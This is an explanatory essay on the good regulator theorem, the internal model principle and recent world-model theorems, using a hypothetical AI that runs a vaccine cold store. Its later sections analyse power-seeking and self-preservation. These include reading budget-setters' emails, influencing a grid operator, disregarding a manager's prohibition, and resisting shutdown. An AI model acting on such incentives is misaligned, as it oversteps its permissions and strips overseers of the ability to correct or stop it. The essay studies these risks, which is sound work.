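But suppose the price could be £150, £300 or £800, and the AI learns it only in the morning. At £150, it should hire the cooler if the chance is 20 per cent but not if it is 10. At £800, it should hire it if the chance is 90 per cent but not if it is 60. The AI now has to remember which of the four forecasts it read, which takes two bits. If the forecast could give any probability and the price could be anything up to £1,000, it would have to store the probability itself. It still wouldn't need the wording of the forecast or the name of the forecaster, because neither affects its decisions.

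The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best response to every possible Y is the same for both, so a regulator that distinguished between them would store more than it needed. If they lead to different posteriors, the best response differs for some Y, and a regulator that had stored the same M in both cases could not tell which action to take. Wentworth assumed for simplicity that only one response is optimal, but argued that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

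This theorem does establish something about models, but only under strong conditions. An AI with plenty of memory could keep every forecast it read, and so store far more than it needs to calculate the posterior. A reviewer of Wentworth's post took the result to imply that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. That is a reasonable expectation, but the theorem supports it only to the extent that training produces nearly optimal decisions and economical storage, and that the tasks depend on the relevant parts of the world. For example, if none of the AI's decisions depends on the direction of the wind, the theorem doesn't imply that the AI will store it.

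### Entropy with partial information

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result about posteriors also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. An AI that maximizes expected utility can find the best action for each observation separately, but one that minimizes entropy can't, because the overall entropy depends on how outcomes vary across observations. If the stock is always at 5 °C after one forecast and always at 7 °C after another, its temperature has zero entropy given either forecast. But if the two forecasts are equally common, the overall entropy is 1 bit.

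*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that the result does hold when the regulator sees only X, which may be just part of what affects the outcome. For example, the regulator might see five bits of a ten-bit state. Chance can also affect both the system and the outcome. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy without needless randomness still takes one fixed action for each observation, and the same action for any two observations that lead to the same posterior.

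The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, and strictly greater if the distributions differ. Suppose that after some observation the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the one that would result from always taking r₁ after that observation and the one that would result from always taking r₂. If these two distributions differ, the regulator could achieve a lower entropy by always taking whichever action gives the lower-entropy distribution. If they are the same, the randomness is unnecessary. The same reasoning covers two observations with the same posterior, because responding to them differently has the same effect on the outcomes as choosing between the actions at random.

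Harwood stresses that this theorem, like the 1970 theorem and Wentworth's simpler versions, is behavioural and not structural. The theorems describe how a regulator's actions depend on its inputs, but not what happens inside it. An AI that calculates the chance of a hot day could behave identically to a printed table that lists an action for each forecast. The generalization still allows a regulator that always does the same thing, like the groundwater pump. These theorems therefore can't show whether an AI has an internal model of the electricity grid, even if the AI is known to be optimal.

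### The thermostat objection

An AI that sets the compressor according to the weather fits the 1970 setup, but an ordinary thermostat doesn't. In a comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is Z, not the conditions outside, which belong to S. By this reasoning, the theorem doesn't apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls. A thermostat also doesn't need information about how much heat the boiler delivers. With a boiler twice as powerful, the thermostat would work as well as before, and the room would stay warm in colder weather.

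A commenter on Harwood's generalization made the same point, that a thermostat regulates a room "without modelling or learning anything". The commenter added that regulation means keeping something nearly constant over time, but the theorem includes neither time nor a target temperature.

On the point about time, Harwood replied that the diagram shows a single timestep, and that copies of it can be chained so that the temperature at one moment helps determine the temperature at the next. On the target, Harwood agreed that low entropy isn't sufficient for success, but argued that it is often necessary. A thermostat could average 25 °C by spreading the temperature evenly between −25 and 75 °C, but a better one would keep it close to 25 °C. Harwood also called the setup a toy model, of little use for most practical control engineering, and suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might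 be a better name.

Kennaway rejected the chain, partly because time is continuous and partly because the thermostat's next action should depend on the last outcome, not on the outside conditions. Another commenter thought short timesteps were harmless, since heat takes a while to reach the sensor. Even if the chain is legitimate, it gives little support to the claim that regulators need models. It has to treat the current temperature as the system's state, and the thermostat's "model" of that state is a switch that closes when the room is too cold. The switch contains no information about what made the room cold, and the argument for power-seeking requires a model that does.

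Someone else asked whether a controller with a good enough model of a house could do without an indoor thermometer. Kennaway answered that the model would have to cover the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of the adjoining rooms, the heat from people and pets, and anything else the designer hadn't thought of, and would save only the cost of a thermometer. For the vaccine store, this suggests that a detailed model of the surroundings is most useful when the AI can't measure the stock's temperature directly or has to act before it changes.

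### One task or many

If the AI's only decision is when to run the compressor, it may need just a thermometer and a rule such as "on above 6 °C, off below 4 °C". *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, argues more generally that an agent with one fixed goal needs to model only how its policies affect the outcomes it values. An agent that can estimate the long-run value of each option can choose well without a separate model of how its surroundings work.

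The AI has much more reason to keep a rich model if it may have to do other tasks later. Suppose the manager might ask it next month to store blood, plan deliveries or choose a site for a second store. The AI doesn't yet know which facts about the weather, the roads or the electricity supply will matter, so it has a reason to remember anything that could affect one of those tasks. A general-purpose AI faces this uncertainty about future tasks far more often than a refrigerator controller does.

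A single maintenance goal can also lead to many different decisions. The AI that hired the backup cooler had the same task every day, and needed to remember more only because the price varied. Over several years, a store might face power cuts, broken parts and smaller budgets, and the best response to each could depend on different facts. But the designer can reduce the number of facts that matter. If the store has a battery that can outlast any power cut, the AI should do the same thing whether or not the grid is reliable, so it doesn't need to model the grid.

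## Do newer theorems show that a regulator needs a model of its world?

Some newer theorems show that a regulator needs a model of its world, but only for agents that have to make many different decisions well. Conant and Ashby's proof counts even a fixed response as a model, and Wentworth's repair applies to regulators that keep no more information than they need. The newer theorems define "model" in several other ways, and the most demanding definitions apply to the fewest regulators. An AI with a single upkeep task easily meets the weak definitions. Whether it meets the strong ones depends on the disturbances it faces and how much of them the store can absorb without its help.

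### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, a central result of control theory, in 1976. Its idea is easiest to see in an example. Let y be the number of degrees by which the stock is above a target of 5 °C. Let d be the warming that outside heat would cause if nothing counteracted it, and u the effect of the cooling equipment, so that

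y = u + d.

A simple controller cools in proportion to the error, with u = −Ky. Substituting this gives y = d/(1 + K). If the disturbance is a constant 10 degrees and K is 9, the stock stays 1 degree too warm. A larger K makes the error smaller but never zero, because this controller cools only while there is an error.

Now suppose the controller accumulates past errors. Each hour it changes u by half the current error, in the opposite direction. Starting from u = 0, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving every hour. u settles at −10 and stays there even though no error remains to drive it. The controller can now produce a constant signal by itself, as the disturbance does. In this sense it contains a model of the disturbance.

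This generator cannot fully cancel other kinds of disturbance. If the outside heat rises by 1 degree every hour, the same controller ends up with a constant error of 2 degrees. Removing that error requires a second accumulator. To cancel a daily cycle of heat and cold exactly, a controller needs a part that oscillates once a day.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* states the general result for linear systems whose rules don't change over time. If a controller eventually removes the error completely, and would still do so if the system differed slightly from the designer's assumptions, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The result would not hold without the second condition, because a cause-controlled regulator could measure the heat outside, set u to −10 and reach zero error with no accumulator. But if a worn compressor delivered only 90 per cent of the expected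 cooling, that regulator would leave the stock 1 degree too warm, while the accumulating controller would keep increasing the cooling until the error was gone. For nonlinear systems, the same guarantee requires further assumptions.

The word "completely" limits what the principle implies about maintenance goals. With K at 9, the stock sits at 6 °C, well inside the band. Even a K of 2.5 would keep it just below 8 °C. A store whose temperature may vary by a few degrees therefore doesn't need an internal model in this sense. If it has one, the model may be only a stored number, with no information about where the heat came from.

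Wonham later developed a more general version, which the post *The Internal Model Principle* explains in plain terms. It concerns the combined state of a controller and its environment, and has three main conditions:

- The system stays within a set of good states.
- While it is there, the controller runs by itself, so that its next state depends only on its current one.
- Anyone who could watch the whole sequence of controller states could work out the combined state in which the system started.

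It follows that each combined state in which the system remains has a different controller state. If two of these combined states had the same controller state, both would lead to the same sequence of controller states forever, because the controller runs by itself. But the sequence identifies the starting combined state, so the two must be the same. An observer who knows which combined state goes with each controller state can therefore follow the environment by watching only the controller, which is what "model" means here.

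The condition about identifying the starting state is easy to meet, because an observer can treat two states as one if they never lead to different behaviour by the controller. The condition that the controller runs by itself is much harder to meet. For example, a thermostat that starts the compressor at 6 °C and stops it at 4 °C fails this condition. A running compressor is about to stop at 4.1 °C but not at 5.9 °C, so its next state depends on the temperature. The theorem therefore does not apply to this thermostat, even though the thermostat keeps the vaccines safe.

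### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues dropped these conditions and started from a simpler definition of regulation. They describe a system by pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's internal state and y is the state of its environment. The good set contains all the pairs that count as success. A regulating set, R, is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. An agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

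The thermostat meets this definition. Suppose the stock warms by 1 degree an hour with the compressor off and cools by 1 degree an hour with it on. The system then cycles through four pairs that form a regulating set: (off, 4 °C), (off, 5 °C), (on, 6 °C) and (on, 5 °C).

An observer can now interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. A belief map assigns to each internal state the set of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. For this thermostat, "off" means "the stock is at 4 or 5 °C", and "on" means "the stock is at 5 or 6 °C". The map is consistent if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the stock is at 4 or 5 °C with the compressor off can expect 5 or 6 °C an hour later. If the thermometer then shows 6 °C, the thermostat switches to "on". Its new belief includes the true temperature, but also 5 °C, which the reading has ruled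 out. Virgo and colleagues allow this because a reasoner may forget information. However, a consistent map can't exclude a state that the evidence allows.

Their theorem is that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way, with the true environment as its model. The proof assigns to each internal state x all the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R. If y is assigned to x, then the next pair is also in R, because the system never leaves R, so the next environment state is assigned to the next internal state. A belief map needs this consistency. Since R lies within the good set, the regulator always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

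The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows trivial models. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has no sensors and only one internal state, and achieves its goal merely by existing. It has a single, unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and witness. Many regulators lie in between, and a regulator's beliefs can change about some things but not others. The thermostat's beliefs about the temperature change every few hours. If the description of the environment also includes the electricity grid, the thermostat always believes the grid has enough power to run the compressor.

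Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that an AI running a store will learn how the grid works. It also covers only systems without chance events so far.

### Regulation as compression

*The Algorithmic Regulator* replaces belief with shared information. It measures regulation by the length of the shortest program that would print a record of the outcome. A short program can print "in range" a thousand times, but a record that rises and falls with the weather takes a much longer one. If the shortest program is a bits long with the regulator working and b bits long without it, the gain from regulation is Δ = b − a.

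The regulator R contains a model of the world W if the two share information. The amount they share, M(W:R), is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. Suppose a person sees only the regulated record and considers which world and regulator could have produced it. If the person starts by giving each possible program of length L a probability of 2^−L, then for any such pair

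P(W, R | record) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If the gain is 100 bits and the regulator shares 80 bits with the world, the pair's probability is at most C/2²⁰, or about a millionth of C.

The derivation has three steps. The probability of a pair, given the record, is roughly 2^(a − K(W,R)), where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest joint description. That length equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R), where K(W) and K(R) are the lengths of the separate descriptions. Finally, K(W) must be at least about b, because running the world without the regulator would print the unregulated record. The exponent is therefore at most a − b + M(W:R), up to a constant, which equals M(W:R) − Δ.

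*The Algorithmic Regulator* concludes that the chance of M(W:R) being k or more bits below the gain Δ is at most a constant times 2^−k, so a large gain would make low shared information exponentially unlikely. But this doesn't follow from the limit on each pair, because there may be an enormous number of pairs. A thermostat's program is short, so it can share only a little information with the world. Yet it could turn any of 2¹⁰⁰ different weather histories into the same hourly record of "in range". Each history has a tiny probability, but their total probability need not be small. A gain of 100 bits is therefore weak evidence that the regulator has a model of the weather.

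### The triviality worry

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle do not prove that intelligent agents need internal models, although philosophers and engineers have often cited them as proof. Thobani's reason is that their definitions of "model" also apply to objects that plainly have no internal model.

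One of Thobani's examples is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. The spring's length depends on the height of the ground under the wheel, with one length for each height. If the bumps gradually die away, the bicycle meets all the conditions of Wonham's general version, so the spring counts as a model of the terrain. But the spring doesn't use its length to predict anything. Its length carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could use the spring to simulate the road ahead.

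A defender of the principle could add a condition that the environment must no longer affect the controller. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock far up the beach or drags it down to the seabed, and the rock then stays where it is. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. The rock's position depends on which kind of wave came first, and the clock's reading depends on how many waves have come since, so together they correspond to the height of the current wave. The rock therefore meets the definition of a model of the sea. But it does nothing with this information, and sorting its countless clock readings into "high" and "low" requires already knowing about the waves.

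Thobani suggests that a genuine model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its actions. There is a modest case that the accumulating controller meets this standard. When there is no error, it keeps supplying the 10 degrees of cooling that the store depends on, which amounts to predicting that the disturbance will stay the same. The other definitions do less well by this standard. Virgo and colleagues openly count trivial models as models. The compression approach excludes the rock because it doesn't make the waves any simpler, but still admits the spring because it smooths the ride.

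To avoid the worry, a theorem would have to show that correct predictions can be recovered from an agent's behaviour without using a mapping that someone built from knowledge of the environment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two such theorems.

### Agents that cope with many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent with one fixed goal that must do well after any of many changes to its environment. These changes are interventions on single variables, such as forcing the power off or raising the outside temperature by 3 degrees, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain before it acts. The model here is a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities.

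Their theorem is that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that influences its success. This holds for almost all tasks, apart from some finely balanced exceptions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected result, an observer can still recover an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links.

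The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the AI can hire a generator for £300 to protect £1,000 worth of vaccines from a power cut, which is worthwhile if the chance of a cut is more than 30 per cent. Suppose also that engineers will disconnect the line with probability q and otherwise leave the grid alone. If the natural chance of a cut is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. An observer who sees the AI start hiring generators once q exceeds 0.2 can solve 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.3 and conclude that p is 12.5 per cent. By mixing interventions on other variables, such as storms or the age of the cables, the observer can work out how those variables affect the grid.

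Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor moving to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. They also show that such a causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the same variables. An AI that was robust enough at keeping vaccines cold would therefore have much of the knowledge it needed for other projects in the same surroundings.

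Two assumptions matter for a regulator. One is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Hiring a generator satisfies this assumption because it doesn't change the chance of a power cut, but running a compressor doesn't, because it changes the temperature. Richens and Everitt made the assumption to simplify the proof and expected that others could remove it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan removed it in 2025, extending the result to sequences of decisions in which actions affect the environment.

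The other assumption is that the best decision depends on the probabilities. This assumption fails if the agent can already observe everything its success depends on. If the AI could wait to see whether the power had failed before starting its own generator, it would do the right thing without knowing how often power cuts happen or why.

### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Here a world model is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach this state, take that action, then reach another state", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance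 of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate each probability from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 0.2 and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.06 for goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.006 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can do reasonably well at long enough goals.

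In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. One example involves a worn compressor that starts on 70 per cent of attempts. In each bet, the agent can press a green button and succeed if the compressor then starts at most k times in ten attempts, or press a red button and succeed if it starts more than k times. A perfect agent presses red when k is 6 or less, since more than six starts are likely, and green when k is 7 or more. An observer who knew nothing about the compressor could see where the agent changes buttons and infer that the compressor starts about seven times in ten, whereas the rock's behaviour allowed no such inference.

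Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents don't need a world model in this sense. An agent can be optimal for every goal that it must achieve in the next step even if its choices put no limit on what the probabilities could be. This helps answer the worry that the definition of a model is trivial, since some successful agents don't meet it. Like the good regulator theorems, though, this theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

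They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The average error was still lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Two papers from 2026 relaxed the assumptions. The 2025 proof required an agent that never acts at random and that can observe the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both requirements for agents that achieve more than half the best possible chance of success. The result holds even if the agent can observe nothing, because the goals still refer to the true states, and the agent has to know the probabilities to choose the option more likely to succeed. Cifuentes points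 out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may need no knowledge of the world behind the observations. An AI that had to keep the thermometer reading between 2 and 8 °C might therefore need to know less than one that had to keep the vaccines themselves in that range.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average over a set of tests, rather than on every goal. Nayebi also proved that if an agent can't see the whole state, its memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

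### Does one upkeep goal test enough?

The 2025 theorem doesn't apply directly to an AI whose only task is to keep vaccines cold. It recovers a model from how the agent pursues many goals, and this AI has only one. The goals the theorem uses also don't include "always stay in the band", although a long run of hours in the band can be written as a sequence of steps. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false here because the AI can't restore a spoiled batch of vaccines.

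Different disturbances could still serve the same purpose as the different goals in the proof, if they gave the AI enough different choices. Suppose that during a power cut the AI can either wait, using a battery, or send the vaccines to another hospital. One batch in ten spoils on the way. The power returns each hour with probability p. If the battery has b hours left, the chance that it runs out before the power returns is (1 − p)^b, so the AI should wait only if this is less than 0.1. If it waits with eight hours left but sends the vaccines away with seven, an observer can work out that p is between about 25 and 28 per cent. Because the battery's charge varies from one cut to the next, the AI faces something like the series of bets in the proof.

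If the store instead has a battery that always has 24 hours left when a cut begins, the AI waits every time, and the observer learns only that p is at least about 9 per cent. The longer the battery lasts, the less the AI's choice reveals about p, until the AI needs no model of the grid.

The 2024 theorem is a better fit, because it requires only one goal. If the AI made nearly the best decision after every possible change to the weather, the grid, the supplier and the budget, its policy would contain a causal model of all of them. Of these theorems, this one gives the strongest support to the second step of the argument for power-seeking. But it applies only if the AI copes with every kind of change, including unfamiliar ones. An AI that handles hot days and short power cuts well but calls a technician for anything else doesn't meet this condition. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that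 is robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.

The error bound for agents with many goals is also loose for rare events, because the permitted error shrinks more slowly than the probability. If a flood has a probability of 0.001, with δ still at 0.1 and goals still of up to 101 steps, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. An agent could do well by this standard without a useful estimate of how likely a flood is. Such events may matter most for a store that has to last for decades.

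Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, directly addressed the case of a single goal. They considered an agent that chooses one of m actions in each of n states and follows the best possible policy for one reward, which could be 1 in the band and 0 outside it. They proved that someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn exactly n log₂ m bits about it from seeing the policy.

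For a store with five possible temperatures and a compressor that is on or off, this is 5 bits. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible policies. Swapping the effects of "on" and "off" at one temperature gives an equally likely environment in which a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in 1/32 of all the environments, so seeing which policy the agent follows narrows the possible environments by a factor of 32. The result is the same whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward, or long-run average reward.

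Five bits is very little compared with a complete description of this small environment, which would need 40 separate probabilities. The policy shows only whether "on" or "off" is better at each temperature. Even a policy of leaving the equipment on at all five temperatures would convey 5 bits, because someone with no prior knowledge couldn't have known that this was best. Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is perfect, never random and without memory, and that the agent sees the whole state. They leave policies that are good but not perfect to future work, although a store that only has to stay within a band will often have one of those.

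### The theorems compared

| Result | Main conditions | What counts as a model | Can the model be trivial? | Does it cover one upkeep goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle, linear version | The error falls to exactly zero, even if the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong | A copy of the process that generates the disturbance | Nearly: it may be one stored number | Only if the band has no width |
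| Internal model principle, general version | The controller runs by itself while the system is in a good state | A one-to-one match between states | Yes, as with the rock | Not for an ordinary thermostat |
| Virgo and colleagues | The system stays in a regulating set, and nothing happens by chance | Beliefs that an observer can attribute | Yes, as with the doorstop | Yes |
| *The Algorithmic Regulator* | The regulator makes the record simpler, and short programs are more probable | Information shared with the world | Yes, as with the bicycle spring | Yes, but a thermostat can do well while sharing little |
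| Richens and Everitt | Nearly the best decision after every change to the environment | A causal diagram with probabilities | No | Yes, if the AI must cope with enough kinds of change |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-best success at many goals with several steps | The probability of each result of each action | No | Only if disturbances pose equally varied choices |
| Cifuentes | As above, but the agent may act at random and see only part of the state | The same probabilities | No | As above, and less so if the goal concerns only readings |
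| Nayebi | Good average performance on a set of tests | The same probabilities, or a memory that keeps different predictions apart | Yes, if the tests are too few or too simple | Only for what the task tests |
| Harwood and colleagues | A perfect policy for one reward, without memory | Bits that the policy reveals about the environment | Nearly: one bit for each state if there are two actions | Yes |

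## Does holding a variable steady push an agent to control more of its surroundings?

The best reason to think so is that a regulator gets less information as it improves if it responds only to errors. Smaller errors reveal less about the disturbances that caused them. A thermostat in a store whose temperature never changed would have nothing to respond to. Ashby concluded that an error-controlled regulator "cannot be perfect". To do better, an agent has to detect disturbances before they take effect, and it may then have an incentive to control their causes.

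The table game gives a short proof. Normally R sees which row D has chosen and then picks a column. An error-controlled R sees only the outcome, so its column has to be a fixed function of the outcome. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, R would choose the same column for both, and that outcome would appear twice in the column, which the rules forbid. Every disturbance therefore leads to a different outcome, so R achieves no regulation at all.

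Real thermostats do much better than this because they act many times, and temperatures change gradually. A thermostat can use an error of 1 degree to prevent an error of 5. Ashby gave the example of a land animal, which passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst. If it finds water halfway, it has regulated successfully, even though it got thirsty. The accumulating controller from the previous section can bring its error to zero if the outside heat is constant, but only after a series of errors, and each new disturbance starts another series.

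The cow in Conant and Ashby's paper avoids those first errors by sensing cold air at its skin. Its error-controlled response to cooler blood is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby thought that higher organisms had evolved to make more and more use of information about causes.

### From the thermometer to the budget

The AI in the vaccine store could follow the cow's example in steps. A thermometer among the vials shows warming only after it has begun. A sensor on the outside wall shows the heat before it gets in, and a weather forecast gives a day's notice. Data from the electricity grid could warn of a power cut, and the supplier's accounts could show that it was about to go out of business. The emails of the people who set the budget might show signs of a cut months ahead. Each step gives the AI more time to prepare, but also requires it to look further from the refrigerator and further into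 other people's affairs.

How far this is worth doing depends on how quickly the AI can respond. If the stock is at 5 °C and warms by 1 degree an hour without cooling, it takes three hours to reach 8 °C. An AI with a generator that starts in ten minutes can wait for the thermometer to rise. If a replacement part takes two weeks to arrive, the AI needs two weeks' notice of the breakdown, or a spare on the shelf. In their Principia Cybernetica Web page on methods of control, Heylighen and Joslyn explain that thermostats generally don't need outside sensors. Advance information is necessary when a disturbance is sudden or too fast for feedback, as when someone sees a gun pointing at them and should move before the bullet arrives.

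Forecasts also can't replace the thermometer. An AI that chilled the store before every hot day without checking the result would sometimes cool it too much, and its mistakes could add up until the vaccines froze. Ashby gave error control far more credit than the 1970 paper did, describing it as having "the greatest importance and widest applicability" and devoting the rest of his book to it.

### Sensing a cause and controlling it

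The cow senses the cold wind but does nothing to stop it. Ashby's other examples of early warning are similar. A mouse that notices a cat gets to its hole before the cat strikes, but doesn't control the cat. A merchant cables ahead that a ship with perishable cargo is coming, so that the port can prepare. In each case, information about the cause is enough, because the regulator can prepare for the effects without controlling the cause.

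Researchers have made this distinction precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's decisions and other variables affect each other and the agent's utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that an agent cannot gain by intervening on a variable if no chain of arrows leads from it to the agent's utility. For example, if the store ran entirely on its own solar panels, the AI would gain nothing from influencing the grid.

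Even when there is such a chain, the agent may be unable to affect the variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) therefore says that an agent has an incentive to control only the things it can influence. The agent might *value* control over other things, but this doesn't predict what it will do. By these definitions, the AI would value control over the weather but has no incentive to control it. It does have an incentive to control the grid if it can email the grid's operator.

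A designer could use such a diagram to check an AI's incentives in advance, but only if the diagram is right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can imply the same probabilities, yet only the one with the true causal structure identifies the incentives correctly. Likewise, a diagram that left out the AI's email account would miss the AI's incentive to influence the operator.

Sensing can also create a limited incentive for control. The 2019 paper notes that an agent may benefit from controlling a variable just to make it more informative. The AI would benefit from making the forecast more accurate, but not from making it always read "hot". It might therefore want more sensors, or access to private records, without wanting to change what they record. People could reasonably object to that even if the AI never interfered with the grid.

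### Four ways to satisfy the inequality

The law of requisite variety leaves the choice between sensing and control open. The AI can keep the temperature in the band only if

V(D) ≤ V(R) + K + V(B),

where V(B) is the variety of acceptable temperatures, and the other terms are the disturbances, the responses and the buffering. Imagine a store that faces 32 kinds of disturbance, or 5 bits. The AI has two responses (1 bit), the insulation absorbs 1 bit, and four temperatures are acceptable (2 bits). The right-hand side adds up to 4 bits, so the store is one bit short. There are four ways to make up the difference.

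| Method | Change that closes the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More responses | Four instead of two | Add a second, stronger compressor |
| Fewer disturbances | 16 instead of 32 | Stop power cuts from reaching the compressor, or from happening |
| More buffering | Four disturbances have the same effect, instead of two | Thicken the walls |
| Wider band | Eight acceptable temperatures instead of four | Stock vaccines that tolerate more warmth |

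The AI shouldn't widen its target band itself, because that decision belongs to the pharmacist and the manufacturer. If it did, it would satisfy the inequality but spoil the vaccines.

The second method includes both withdrawal and control. A large battery would keep the store running through power cuts, while enough influence over the grid would let the AI prevent them. Both remove the same rows from the table of disturbances, so the inequality is the same in either case. Similarly, the AI could reduce the effect of door openings by adding an inner door or by keeping the staff out.

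Even an agent that withdraws from disturbances has to take something from its surroundings. Ashby counted the rabbit's burrow and the hermit crab's shell among the defences that protect an animal's essential variables, and both come from the animal's surroundings. A battery costs money and takes up space, but a hospital can see how large it is and decide whether to buy it. The hospital would find it harder to judge the size of an AI's influence over a grid operator and decide whether to allow it.

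Whether an AI would choose a battery or seek influence over the grid depends partly on cost. For example, power cuts might cost the store £2,000 a year in spoiled vaccines. A battery would cost £500 a year and prevent 95 per cent of the loss. Persuading the grid's operator to give the store priority would cost £300 a year in effort and prevent 90 per cent. Including the remaining losses, the battery would cost £600 a year and priority £500, so an AI that minimized cost would choose priority. But if the hospital had already paid for the battery, priority would save at most another £90, which isn't worth £300. A designer can therefore remove much of the incentive to influence the grid by installing a battery first.

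This works only if the AI takes cost into account. An AI whose only goal was to maximize the number of hours in the band would seek both the battery and the priority, because having both leaves less risk than having either alone.

The law of requisite variety also gives a reason not to take over the source of a disturbance. To run the grid, the AI would need responses to storms, surges in demand and faults at distant power stations, which is far more variety than it needs to switch to a battery. This reason is weaker against narrow kinds of influence, such as getting the operator to promise the store priority, because other people would still deal with the storms.

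The manager can forbid the AI to contact the operator, but the goal of keeping a store cold gives the AI no reason to obey. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as another goal the AI acquired in training. Limiting the AI's access is more direct, because an AI that can operate only the compressor and the battery cannot influence the grid, even if it would value doing so.

### Should an agent maximize its variety?

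Heylighen and Joslyn recommend much more than a second compressor. They argue on their Principia Cybernetica Web page about the law that a system should always try to maximize its internal variety, because the possible disturbances are unlimited. For an AI, this comes close to a recommendation to seek power, because money, computer access and authority over staff would all help it deal with many disturbances, including unforeseen ones.

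The inequality doesn't support this advice. If V(D) were infinite, adding any finite number of responses would never close the gap. If V(D) is finite, some finite number of responses is enough, and that number can be small, as the bacterium with only two actions shows.

Having more responses also makes it harder to choose the right one, so extra responses help only if the AI knows enough to choose among them. An AI that picks blindly between two settings, one of which is right, succeeds half the time. With 1,024 settings and still only one right, it would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

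An agent also has more than one kind of variety to maximize. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a "sum rule" that a system with given parts can gain variety in its small, separate actions only by losing variety in its large, coordinated ones. For example, if two cooling units can each be on or off and switch independently, they have 2 bits of variety at the scale of one unit and none at the scale of both together. If one switch operates both, they have 1 bit at each scale. The total is 2 bits either way, and which arrangement is better depends on whether the rooms they cool warm up separately or together.

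*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) concludes that natural selection should lead to organisms whose complexity matches that of their environment, which is almost the opposite of Heylighen and Joslyn's conclusion. Small disturbances can have little effect on large structures, as raindrops have little effect on a solid surface. A mismatch in either direction is harmful, and an organism with too much variety would waste resources on responses it didn't need.

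Heylighen and Joslyn are still right that some disturbances will be unforeseen, and a store needs a way to deal with them. A simple one is to give the AI a technician's phone number. The technician greatly increases the variety of responses available to the store without giving the AI any more control.

### Switching off as a disturbance

An AI that is off has only one response, doing nothing, so V(R) falls to zero. Shutdown doesn't warm the vaccines directly, but it takes away the AI's ability to respond, much like the lost arm or stuck rudder in Ashby's examples. If the goal is for the store to stay cold, and nothing else can cool it, the AI has as much reason to prevent its own shutdown as to prevent a compressor breakdown. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point about a robot servant: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

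*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes this line and analyses the incentive more exactly. Thornley proves that, under some general conditions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what happens afterwards. The manager presumably wants the AI to leave the button alone.

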